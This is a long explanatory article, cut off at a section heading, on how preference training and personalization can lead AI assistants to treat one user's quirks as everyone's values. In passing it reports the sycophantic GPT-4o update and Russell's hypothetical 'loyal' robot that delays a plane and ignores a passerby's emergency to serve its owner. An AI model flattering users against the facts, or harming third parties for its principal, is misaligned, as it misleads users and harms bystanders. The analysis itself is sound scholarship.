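# Mistaking one user's preferences for general human values

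## How an assistant learns preferences, and how one person's can be mistaken for everyone's

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that produces text, which its developer has trained further to give answers that people want. Nobody can write down a complete rule for what people want, so developers collect judgments from particular people and train the model towards the answers those people prefer. An assistant trained this way mistakes one user's preferences for general human values when it picks up a taste that belongs to one person, or a few, and treats it as something most people share.

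An assistant's principal is the person it acts for and learns its aims from. In everyday use, this is normally the user. During training, many of the judgments come from annotators, who compare model answers for pay or as volunteers. All the annotators behind one training set form its annotator pool. So the people whose preferences shape an assistant are often not the people who later use it.

### From a comparison to a trained assistant

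Assistants usually learn preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled this method up to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. The simulated robot Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 such judgments in less than an hour. The researchers gave those judgments themselves, so the robot learned their idea of a backflip. This hardly matters for backflips, because people agree on what one looks like, but they agree less about the tone, length and caution they want in an assistant's answers.

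For language models, the procedure is that the model writes two answers to a request, called the prompt, and an annotator says which is better. Each such judgment is called a comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of model answers. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was more up to date, but the comparison alone doesn't show whether the caveat helped, hurt or made no difference. Lambert's online textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that a winning answer need not be a good one, since the annotator only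 preferred it to the other answer shown.

Next the developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives it 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice the reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It can therefore score answers to prompts no annotator saw, so a taste that showed up in a few hundred comparisons can spread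 to every topic.

Finally, the developer trains the assistant to raise that score. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength τ discourages the assistant from moving far from its earlier behaviour. The exact optimum for this objective is each answer's old probability multiplied by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's score, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. When τ is small, the score outweighs the old probabilities.

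The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the person judging. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical training record as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, with no field for the annotator's name. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumes every annotator chooses by the same underlying preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the annotator's identity "hidden context", meaning something that affects the choices but is not given to the reward model as input.

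Pooling annotators' comparisons can hide strong individual preferences. Suppose one annotator picks the shorter answer in 19 of 20 comparisons, and another picks the longer answer in 19 of 20. In the pooled data, the shorter answer wins 20 of 40 comparisons. If the answers differ only in length, the best-fitting score difference is zero, and the formula gives both people a 50% chance of picking the shorter answer. Two annotators who chose at random would, on average, produce the same pooled record.

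Some refinements allow for human error but not for differences in taste. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Other researchers multiply the score difference by a reliability number for each annotator, so that careful people count as more consistent. As long as that number is positive, the formula still gives everyone the same ranking, which some follow more consistently than others, so a person with different tastes looks like a careless person with the usual ones. The formula that allows for different tastes gives each person i a separate score function r_i: P_i(A over B) = sigmoid(r_i(A) − r_i(B)). *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) starts from this version.

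Dropping the reward model does not help either. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the assistant's weights directly from the comparisons, but it uses the same formula, with an answer's score implied by how far training has raised its probability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO therefore inherits the problem, because it has no account of whose preferences count. It is hard to say how much of a current assistant's preferences come from human comparisons. Developers also use judgments by other AI models, and Lambert notes that the balance in the latest systems is unknown.

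### Three places to store a preference

What an assistant learns from a person can be stored in weights shared by all users, in a reward model specific to one user, or in a user profile included in the model's input. Where it is stored largely determines who else it affects.

Ordinary RLHF stores what it learns from everyone's feedback in one set of shared weights. That feedback can come from users as well as annotators. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added a training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each click expresses one person's reaction to one answer, but once it is used in training, it can change the answers that every other user gets, including people who would have clicked the other button.

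A user-specific reward model scores answers by one person's taste. *In-Context Reward Adaptation* infers that taste from a few of the person's comparisons. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) divides existing designs into those that feed information about the user into a common reward model and those that give each user separate parameters. The main difficulty is that one user supplies few comparisons, so a model trained on them from scratch will overfit, meaning it learns chance features of the sample. Developers can also give each user an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the shared ones. In either design, one user's unusual taste doesn't affect other users unless the developer uses what was learned from that user to update the shared part of the model.

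A user profile consists of stored facts and preferences that the system adds to the model's input alongside the user's request, without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT does this. Since 2024, users have been able to ask it to remember particular facts. Since 2025, a background process has also used past conversations to write a summary of the user. OpenAI rebuilt this feature in 2026. In the company's example, a user who has shown an interest in wildlife photography and quiet dinners asks for help with a trip to Singapore and gets a plan that includes both. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude now have persistent memory too, according to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026).

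One user's profile never enters another user's conversation, so profiles seem the safest of these places for other people. However, a remark saved in a private profile can also help shape the weights that everybody shares. OpenAI says on a help page that it may use chats and saved memories to improve its models when a user has switched on the setting "Improve the model for everyone".

*A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides methods of personalization, which means adapting an assistant to one user, into those that change the input, those that change the weights and those that change the training objective.

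### The blunt user

Imagine a user who, given a plain verdict and the same verdict with caveats, picks the plain one 19 times in 20. She knows her field and finds the caveats a waste of time.

The assistant should become blunt with this user, since personalization is meant to fit her preferences. But this evidence doesn't justify becoming blunt with everyone, because someone reading about a drug interaction for the first time may need the caveat she skips. It also doesn't justify concluding that people in general value bluntness.

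These two mistakes can occur separately. A model may answer everyone bluntly and yet correctly predict that most people like a softer tone. An assistant that serves only the blunt user can still be mistaken about other people. She might ask it to draft a letter to a customer whose order is late, or to guess which of two notices her tenants would prefer. It makes the error if it writes and guesses as though customers and tenants shared her taste. A line in her profile can cause this without any change to the model's weights.

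A quirk is a stable preference of one person that most of a stated group does not share. A population preference is the average, or the full distribution, of preferences in that group. An assistant makes the error when it treats a quirk as a population preference, either in how it behaves towards the group or in what it predicts about the group. The group has to be stated because a preference for bluntness might be a quirk among a clinic's patients and the norm among engineers repairing a server. If most of the group shares the user's preference, generalizing from that user gives the right answer.

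The formulas show how training on her preferences would change everyone's answers through shared weights. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to her comparisons alone, with bluntness as the only difference between answers, would score the blunt answer 2.94 higher, which corresponds to a 95% chance that she prefers it. If the old model chose the blunt answer 20% of the time, training with τ = 1 would multiply the odds of a blunt answer by 19, raising its share to 83%. With τ = 2, the share would be 52%. These percentages apply to anyone who sends the prompt. No sensible developer would train a shared model on one user, so the arithmetic illustrates the mechanism but is little guide to the likely size of the effect.

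*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed how 1,396 PRISM participants rated answers from 21 models in late 2023. A typical difference in caution phrases between answers to the same prompt changed the average rating by only 0.05 points on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 5.56 points for a typical difference in length. A user who strongly dislikes caveats is therefore some way from the average participant. But an average near zero could mean that most people are indifferent to caveats, or that people who like them and people who hate them cancel out. Mistaking one user's dislike for everyone's would have very different effects in those two cases.

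### Noise, sycophancy and the majority's taste

Other failures can produce the same behaviour, and they need different remedies.

An assistant fits noise when it learns a preference the user does not have. Someone who chooses between two answers by coin toss has about an 11% chance of picking the blunter one at least five times in six comparisons, and an assistant that adapts to those choices would learn a preference for bluntness that does not exist. More comparisons from the same user fix this problem, but not the separate error of assuming that other people share her quirks. They may make that error worse, because the assistant becomes more confident about a preference that is particular to her.

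With little data, the two are hard to tell apart. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants differed stably in how much they rewarded length, with a spread between people of 0.17 against an average effect of 0.23 on the same scale. But the typical participant had held only six conversations. When the researchers estimated each person's tastes separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two estimates correlated at just 0.02 on average. Simulated data in which people had stable differences of the estimated size gave similarly low correlations, so the result reflects too little data per person and is not evidence that people lack stable tastes. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), a study of how annotators label pairs of sentences and explain their labels, had hundreds of judgments per annotator and found personal patterns that were weak in any single judgment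 but stable and recoverable across many.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts or the situation call for disagreement. If the blunt user proposes a bad plan and the assistant bluntly calls it excellent, it has matched her style but still failed her. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days and thinks the thumbs signal probably contributed, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. As in the blunt-user case, individual reactions changed a model for everyone, but a liking for agreement may be widespread. A developer who trains on it can therefore judge people's preferences correctly and still be wrong to treat them as a guide to good answers.

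Much of the recent literature addresses the opposite error, imposing the majority's taste on an individual. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, object that the dominant methods learn one way of behaving and apply it to all users. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, offers a hypothetical case close to this one. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, training on the average produces a direct assistant that does not suit the 40%. If the percentages were reversed, the assistant would not suit the user who prefers bluntness.

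These errors can do more harm than getting the tone wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Their feedback teaches it to say less about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers benefit slightly from the change, but poorer students, who rely on such advice to work out how to afford college, lose a great deal. Both errors come from leaving out a variable for who is judging, but correcting one can worsen the other. Moving the estimate of one user's taste towards the group average makes the assistant less likely to read too much into a quirk, but slower to give an unusual user what she wants.

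How much the blunt user can distort other people's answers depends on how far people's tastes differ, whose preferences the assistant is supposed to learn, and how much weight a few users carry in a model that millions share. Evidence comes from annotator pools, recommender systems and personalized language models, and some of it suggests that the error is often small. The remedies have to be judged against that evidence, because each one requires more data, weakens privacy or serves people with uncommon tastes less well.

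## What one person's choices can reveal about other people

An assistant that has seen 400 of the blunt user's choices can predict her next one well. What those choices imply about other people depends on how much people differ from one another, and her choices alone provide no information about that.

### Splitting a preference in two

Write person i's liking for blunt answers as a number θ_i, positive for someone who prefers them and negative for someone who prefers the softened version. The number has two parts:

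θ_i = μ + u_i

μ is the average in the stated group, and u_i is person i's deviation from it. The variance of u_i across the group is the between-person variance, τ². (This τ is different from the one used earlier for the strength of the RLHF penalty.) Nobody can observe θ_i directly. Each answer person i gives equals θ_i plus noise with variance σ², because people tire, misread, or react to some other difference between the two texts.

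For real comparisons, the split goes inside the Bradley-Terry formula, so person i picks the blunt answer with probability sigmoid(μ + u_i). The calculations below instead treat each answer as a number with normally distributed noise, so that they have exact solutions.

A user who picks the blunt answer 19 times in 20 has a μ + u_i of about 2.94. The average, μ, might be 2.94, which would make her typical. It might also be 0 or −1, in which case she departs from it by 2.94 or 3.94. All three possibilities give the same probability to every sequence of choices she could make, so her choices cannot show which is right. Statisticians say that μ and u_i are not identifiable from one person's data. More answers from her would give a more precise estimate of the sum, but would not show how much of it is μ and how much is u_i. To learn that, a developer needs answers from other people, or prior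 knowledge about them.

One person's repeated answers reveal the variance of the noise in her answers, σ², but not the between-person variance, τ². If many people answer once each, their answers reveal only the total, τ² + σ². Estimating the two separately requires several people, at least some of whom answer more than once.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, make a similar distinction in words. Disagreement between annotators is noise when it comes from inattention, mistakes or unclear instructions, and signal when the task makes people draw on their own beliefs and experience. τ² should be near zero when annotators count how often a name appears in a document, but not when they judge whether a remark is sexist. Strict instructions can also hide real differences. Kraus and Kroll retell how UCLA researchers' rules for coding television violence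 put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series, *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coders agreed with one another, but many viewers would probably have disagreed with them.

### What 400 answers are worth

Suppose n people, drawn at random from the group, give m answers each. The mean of all their answers equals μ, plus the average of n personal departures, plus the average of nm pieces of noise. As an estimate of μ, it therefore has an error variance of

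τ²/n + σ²/(nm)

Asking the same people more questions raises m, which reduces the noise but leaves τ²/n where it was.

If τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, a single answer reflects more noise than real difference between people. With these values, 400 answers from one person give an error variance of 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. The same number of answers from 40 people, 10 each, gives 0.025 + 0.01 = 0.035, about 29 times smaller. If 400 people answer once each, the error variance falls to 0.0125.

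A single answer from a new person has variance τ² + σ² = 5, so N such answers have an error variance of 5/N, which equals 1.01 when N is 4.95. The blunt user's 400 answers are therefore worth about five answers from five different people as evidence about the average, and even a million answers from her would be worth no more than five.

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise shows that the variance of an average over annotators is inversely proportional to the number of annotators. The number of people sampled therefore matters, but they also have to come from the group whose preferences the developer wants to learn, since a sample of forty engineers is informative about engineers.

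When people's preferences differ little, one user who gives many answers is a good guide to everyone's. If τ² were 0.01 instead of 1, her 400 answers would be about as informative as answers from 200 people. Some real preferences may be closer to this case. In Chen and colleagues' estimates from PRISM, the spread between people in their preference for longer answers was about three-quarters of the average effect. If that spread is a standard deviation and the preferences are normally distributed, about 9% of people would prefer the shorter answer. An assistant that used one random participant to guess whether other people prefer longer or shorter answers would usually be right, but it could badly misjudge how strong their preferences are.

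### How far to move the estimate

Suppose that before seeing any answers, the developer's best guess at μ is 0, with a variance of 0.25. This starting belief is called the prior. The blunt user's 400 answers then average 2. How far should the developer move this guess from 0 towards 2?

The estimate of her own next answers moves almost all the way to her mean. Before the data, the uncertainty about her was 0.25 for the average plus 1 for her departure from it, or 1.25 in total. The noise left in her mean is 4/400 = 0.01. The weight on her mean is therefore 1.25/(1.25 + 0.01), or 99%, and the estimate is 1.98.

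In the estimate of the group's average, her record gets a weight of only 0.25/(0.25 + 1.01), or 20%. The estimate is 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Shrinkage, the pull towards the prior guess, is therefore slight for her and strong for everyone else. The reason is easier to see in terms of people. A prior with a variance of 0.25 carries as much information as 5/0.25 = 20 single answers from different people. Her record adds as much as five more such answers, so it supplies five out of 25, or 20%, of the total.

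Her preference for bluntness is still some evidence about other people. Under the same assumptions, it raises the chance that a randomly chosen stranger prefers bluntness from 50% to about 64%. More than a third of strangers still don't, so the assistant drafting her letter to a customer should not simply copy her style.

A model with no term for the person treats her 400 answers as if 400 people had given them. Its estimate moves 96% of the way, to 1.92, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 instead of 0.45. It puts 95% of its probability between 1.73 and 2.12, even though the data are quite compatible with an average of zero.

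| Answers from one user | Weight on her mean when predicting her | Weight when estimating the average | Weight on the average if τ² is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 5% | 6% |
| 10 | 76% | 15% | 38% |
| 100 | 97% | 19% | 86% |
| 400 | 99% | 20% | 96% |

Leaving out τ² does almost no harm after one answer, but the harm grows as she gives more answers, even though more data usually helps.

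The 20% weight depends on how much people's tastes vary and how well the developer already knows the average, and the developer cannot check either from her answers. If people's tastes varied less, with τ² = 0.05, the right weight would be 81%. If the developer already knew the average well, with a prior variance of 0.05, it would be about 5%. Because the right weight differs from one preference to the next, a developer cannot fix the problem by telling a model to generalize less from individuals.

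### The case for projecting

Psychologists have long studied how people infer others' preferences from their own. Ross, Greene and House gave the phenomenon its usual name in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which rebuilds their questionnaires as a test for language-model agents, 504 Stanford students took part. In the best-known part, the researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign, such as one that read "Repent!". Those who agreed estimated that 62% of students would do it, while those who refused estimated 29%. The two estimates cannot both be right, and Ross and colleagues called the tendency to judge others by one's own choices an egocentric bias.

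The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that such a gap need not be a bias, and *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999) restates the argument. Suppose two people want to know what share of the chips in a bag are blue. One draws a blue chip and the other draws a red one. Their estimates should differ because they have seen different evidence. If one draw should not change an estimate, neither should the next, and even 100,000 draws would leave it unchanged. A person's own choice is also a sample of one, and it is no less informative about other people than a stranger's choice.

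The size of the gap depends on the prior. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) gives the calculation for a uniform prior, in which every possible share of blue chips is equally likely at the start. After k blue chips in n draws, the best estimate of the probability that the next chip is blue is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is the same as adding one blue chip and one red chip to the sample. The estimate is 2/3 after one blue chip and 1/3 after one red chip, a gap of 33 points, which matches the gap between the Stanford students who agreed and those who refused. Real students presumably knew more about other students than a uniform prior reflects, and the more they knew, the smaller the justified gap.

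Dawes has a small example that also shows whose guesses get worse when people project their own answers onto others. Three people answer yes or no to two questions. Only person 2 says yes to the first, and only person 2 says no to the second. Everyone then guesses what share of the three said yes to each question. If they always guess 1/2, the mean squared error is 1/36, or 0.028. If they instead guess 5/9 when they said yes themselves and 4/9 when they said no, it falls to 2/81, or 0.025. But the error falls only for persons 1 and 3, to 0.012, while person 2's rises to 0.049. Projection helps on average because most people are in the majority, but it fails for people whose answers are unusual.

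*A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect* (Vanberg, 2019) makes explicit that projection is justified only when people's tastes have a common source that the person guessing is unsure about. In its model, there are two equally likely states of the world, and each person's inclination matches the true state with probability p. Someone who feels inclined towards an option should then expect another person to share the inclination with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 82% for p = 0.9, but only 52% for p = 0.6. In the shrinkage example, the uncertainty about the common source is the prior variance on μ. If that variance were zero, the user's taste would be no evidence of anyone else's.

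Projection has also improved real predictions. Dawes describes a study in which students in Oregon guessed how most Berkeley students had answered items on a personality test. They tended to be accurate when they guessed that the majority agreed with them, and had no accuracy when they guessed that it disagreed. In another study he cites, consumers predicting the results of a consumer survey gave their own answers too little weight. MBA students did not underweight their own answers, but they were projecting onto a group they did not resemble, and their answers were negatively related to those of consumers.

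But people also project their own views onto others too much. Krueger and Clement asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements, such as "I like poetry", and what percentage of adults would agree. They compared the guesses with the true percentages, taken from a test manual. Students tended to overestimate agreement with the statements they endorsed. This bias persisted even when students were warned about it or given the correct figure after every guess. Even so, projecting was useful. The guesses were modestly accurate, and that accuracy disappeared once the researchers statistically removed the effect of the students' own answers.

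The students could not tell how typical they were. Those with typical answers projected their answers onto other people no more than those with unusual answers did, and the correlation between typicality and projection was 0.003. This result is expected if a person's answers contain no information about how unusual those answers are.

When other people's answers were available, the students underused them. In a second experiment, a student's own answer shifted their estimate by 21 points and a randomly chosen stranger's answer shifted it by about 10, although the two are statistically equal evidence. In a third, participants learned that 20 randomly met students had all agreed to wear the sign. Those who would have agreed themselves then put overall agreement at 67%, and those who would have refused put it at 52%. That is a gap of 15 points, but after 20 unanimous answers, one more answer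 justifies a gap of less than 5.

Dawes accepts that giving one's own response more weight than another person's is a truly false consensus, so the dispute is mostly about when inferring from one's own response becomes a bias. These students gave their own responses roughly twice the weight of a stranger's. A preference model fitted without τ² would overweight one person much more, counting the blunt user's record as evidence from 400 people when it is worth evidence from five.

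A vaguely worded preference can be easier to mistake for a widely shared one. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports a larger false consensus effect on items that leave more room for interpretation. If "prefers clear answers" means two sentences to one user and a worked example to another, a system that stores only the phrase may count them as agreeing.

### Whether a language model can supply the prior

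A developer could take a prior from surveys, or perhaps from the assistant itself, since language models train on large amounts of text about what people like and believe. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how accurate that knowledge is by the number of real people it is equivalent to. A model is worth r respondents if its guesses at survey results are as accurate, on average, as the results from a random sample of r people. Combining its guesses with the answers of n independent respondents, using the best weights, gives an estimate worth n + r respondents.

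Across 961 questions from seven survey programmes, sixteen models were each worth between 6 and 23 respondents. The range rose to between 7 and 49 on 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training, largely because those polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better. The prior in the shrinkage example, worth 20 people, is close to what a strong current model supplies on the older surveys. With a prior worth 23 people, one user's answer to a survey question should get a weight of 1/24, or about 4%, compared with a third under Dawes's uniform prior.

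These are averages, and the errors on some questions are much larger. Half of the best model's squared error came from the tenth of questions it predicted worst. On surveys of populations with less presence online, including Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, it was worth only 13 to 17 respondents. Prior knowledge of those populations is poorer, so a single user from one of them should move the estimate further. Survey questions also don't closely resemble comparisons between two assistant answers, so a model that predicts election polls well may be worse at predicting how many people dislike caveats.

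Asking a second model helps little, because the models make mostly the same mistakes. All sixteen together were worth 25 respondents, and the best one alone was worth 23. When the best model missed by more than five points, the runner-up erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Adding other people's real answers to the prompt helped more. On a set of weekly American polls, the strongest model alone was worth 31 respondents. That rose to 38 when the researchers gave it results from three other questions, and to 50 when they gave it half the survey. For a subgroup, such as one party's voters, the model alone was worth 27 members of that group, but 163 when it also had the overall result.

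A model may also have this knowledge and still not answer in line with it. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 59 questions from an American survey about the economy. The researchers asked models to state what percentage of people chose each option, and separately to play individual respondents, whose answers the researchers counted. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey. For Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model trained as an assistant, the error was 18.5% when it stated percentages and 42.7% when it played respondents. Splitting the answers equally between the options would have given an error of 27.1%. The base model, without the assistant training, had errors of 22.3% and 27.4% respectively.

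So the assistant version was better at describing people but much worse at imitating their variety. When playing respondents, the assistant models also roughly doubled the differences between political and social groups, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their true size. Role-play is therefore a poor way to estimate τ², even if a model's stated percentages are a reasonable guide to μ.

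*Speak vs. Know* (2026) draws a similar contrast between the answer a model would itself give and the distribution it states for a group, and finds the stated distribution closer in shape to human opinion. A developer who wants to use the stated distribution has to ask the model for it and combine it with the user's data, which fitting Bradley-Terry scores does not do.

Researchers have found some direct evidence of false consensus in language models, though only in old ones. *People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) presented four hypothetical stories from the Stanford research to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, with each model playing 40 invented students. When the models chose freely, they often picked the same option every time, so the researchers told them which option they had chosen and asked how many people would agree. In a story about a term paper, Claude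 3 estimated support for working alone at 60% when told it had chosen that option, and at 40% when told it had chosen group work. GPT-4 estimated about 60% either way. Each model showed a statistically significant effect in three of the four stories, mostly weaker than in humans. Prompts that made the models reason repeatedly could reduce the effect.

Some gap is reasonable by Dawes's argument, since the assigned choice is one piece of evidence about students. If two guessers start with the same prior, worth r people's answers, and each then sees one answer opposite to the other's, their estimates should differ by 1/(r + 1). A 20-point gap fits a prior worth four people's answers. Bang and colleagues found that guessing equal shares for every option is worth that much, and that the weakest model they tested is worth six. Claude 3 therefore probably shifted its estimate too far in that story,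 unless it took the assigned choice as a hint about the expected answer. The experiment gave each model only one choice, so it did not test what happens after hundreds of choices by one user, where leaving out τ² causes the most error.

### Learning from many people at once

A developer with many users can estimate μ and τ² from those users' data. A hierarchical model treats each person's preferences as a separate draw from one population distribution, and estimates the distribution and the individual preferences together. It shrinks each person's estimate toward μ by an amount determined from the data.

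Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their actions. Applied to several people as if they were one, it infers a single set of goals to explain everyone's behaviour. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) instead gave each person a separate reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and put a prior on the population that those functions come from.

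One of their algorithms draws many candidate populations at random. From each candidate, it draws a reward function for every demonstrator and a number for how reliably that person picks the best action. It then calculates how probable the recorded actions would be and gives more weight to the candidates that best explain all the demonstrators together. Because the model represents reliability and reward separately, it can attribute unusual actions to unusual goals rather than carelessness. Recent neural reward models also separate shared preferences from personal ones.

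People with similar preferences can sometimes be a better guide to what someone wants than the population average. In *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators*, Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020) consider drivers with different destinations and different priorities for safety and speed. Their method looks for the weighted mix of earlier demonstrators' goals that comes closest to the goals of the new task, and gives less weight to demonstrators whose goals are still uncertain. An assistant using this method could learn about the blunt user from other blunt users without being pulled towards the preferences of people who like caveats. However, it would first need to know something about her to tell whom she resembles.

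People with different tastes can also share a sense of how different two items are. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) studies a model in which d numbers describe each item and each user has an ideal point, the item that would suit them perfectly. Users prefer whichever of two items is closer to their ideal. They all share a metric, the rule for measuring closeness, which sets how much each feature matters and how features combine. For example, two people might agree that a change of tone is a bigger difference than a change of length but disagree about which tone is best.

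The metric has D = d(d + 1)/2 unknown numbers and each user's ideal point has d, so learning everything for K users takes at least D + dK comparisons. Learning from one user's data alone would take at least D + d. With 10 features and 100 users, the shared model needs at least 1,055 comparisons, about 11 per user, while 100 separate models would need at least 6,500. These counts assume that each comparison reveals exactly how much closer one item is to the user's ideal point. Real choices show only which item won, sometimes wrongly, so they require more data, but Canal and colleagues prove that sharing the metric still reduces the number of comparisons needed per user.

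This kind of sharing does not pull anyone's ideal point towards the average, so it preserves individual quirks. Each user must still supply at least d comparisons, because other people's answers don't reveal that user's ideal point.

D + d suitable comparisons from a single user can reveal the whole metric. Applying it to everyone is valid only under the model's assumption that all users share the same metric. Testing that assumption would take comparisons from at least one other person.

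## Whose preferences the assistant is meant to learn

Whether an assistant is wrong to adopt the blunt user's taste depends on what its developer wants it to learn. If the target is her wishes in one task, such as summarizing a contract for her own use, the assistant is right to leave out the caveats even if nobody else would want that. If the target is her values in general, the assistant can misjudge her by generalizing from that task, since she may want no caveats in a contract summary but every caveat in a letter about her own scan results. If the target is a set of values suitable for guiding actions that affect others, such as answering her tenants or setting the default tone for millions of users, it matters how unusual her preferences are.

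### Narrow and ambitious value learning

In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano describes two ends of a spectrum. A narrow learner learns a person's subgoals, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct mistakes she would recognize as mistakes, but it doesn't pursue very different short-term goals, even if they would serve her better in the long run. An ambitious learner might pursue those different goals. It learns her preferences about very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if she died tomorrow.

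Christiano thinks ambitious learning is hard for reasons that more data would not remove. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and he doubts that in many of these cases there is a single fact about what a person wants. He argues that narrow learning is more useful than it looks. Some goals, such as staying in control of one's AI systems, are clear enough to learn, and an assistant can keep asking questions as circumstances change. But he worries that a sufficiently clever machine could make far better plans than its users, and that narrow learning may not be enough to put those plans to use.

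His description of the ambitious end moves from one person to everybody. In it, the same system that could carry on one person's goals could also rebuild "the kind of civilization we would want" if humanity disappeared. But learning one person's long-term values, however accurately, is not enough to determine what "we" would want unless people's values agree.

Even in the narrow example, the assistant needs some idea of what other people find inconvenient to avoid inconveniencing them. If it assumes that everyone likes a 7 a.m. meeting as much as its user does, it fails at the task she gave it.

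A person's values also change. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average over time. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has an assistant with its own estimate of its user's values. At each step the estimate moves a fraction λ of the way to the user's current values, while the assistant pulls the user back towards the estimate with strength α. Experience pulls the user towards values that suit present conditions. If those conditions drift steadily and other influences cancel out, the equations imply that the user's values lag 1 + α/λ times as far behind as they would without the assistant, or twice as far when α equals λ. Nothing in the model prompts the user to leave, because people use an assistant more the better it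 matches them, even when both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Their equations are assumed rather than measured, but they give a reason to doubt that the closest possible match is always good for the user.

### Whether one user's preferences are enough

A developer might hope to avoid the problem of other people by building an assistant that attends only to its user. The argument for this needs four premises:

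1. The assistant acts for one person.
2. It owes other people no more consideration than she would give them.
3. Her choices are enough to work out what she would want in cases she has never addressed.
4. What it learns from her changes its behaviour only when it is working for her.

If all four are true, the user's quirks are facts about the person the assistant serves, and it has little reason to consider how common they are.

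Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, calls such a machine "loyal AI" and rejects it, mainly because its actions affect third parties. In his example, the robot Robbie finds that its owner, Harriet, has a meeting with the secretary-general on the evening of her anniversary dinner, so it arranges for the secretary-general's plane to be delayed. Harriet's preferences would rule this out only if she cared about the other people affected. Making her legally liable would only give Robbie a reason to avoid detection. Much of what a loyal robot might do is legal anyway, such as pushing in at the checkout or ignoring a passerby's heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream doesn't melt.

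In *Russell's Human Compatible* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson replies that this story works only if Harriet alone has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone has one, the other robots will watch for cheating and coordinate to discourage it, so the problem is no worse than with clever human servants. Hanson adds that Russell's own alternative has the same problem. Russell accepts that nobody would buy a robot that cared about everyone equally, so Robbie must favour Harriet somewhat, and any extra weight on her could lead it to jump the queue.

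Hanson's reply is persuasive about deliberate cheating, provided the other robots are about as capable as Robbie and can see what it does. It doesn't help when Harriet is considerate but her robot misjudges what other people want. For example, a curt letter to a customer breaks no rule that the other robots could enforce. The customer's own assistant could explain what the customer prefers, but then Harriet's robot would be learning from someone other than Harriet.

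Russell instead argues that, because human tastes vary, a machine should predict people's preferences without adopting them. A robot in a vegetarian household learns that its owners don't eat meat, but it will still cook meat for neighbours who borrow it. In principle, machines could learn a separate preference model for each of the world's eight billion people, and they would rarely start from scratch because people have so much in common.

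Keeping track of who holds each preference in this way would prevent much of the error. Ordinary RLHF does not do this, because the reward model's score is both the estimate of what people prefer and the quantity the assistant is trained to increase. A user profile comes closer to Russell's design, but the model still has to apply each stored preference only where it is relevant.

### Cases the user never addressed

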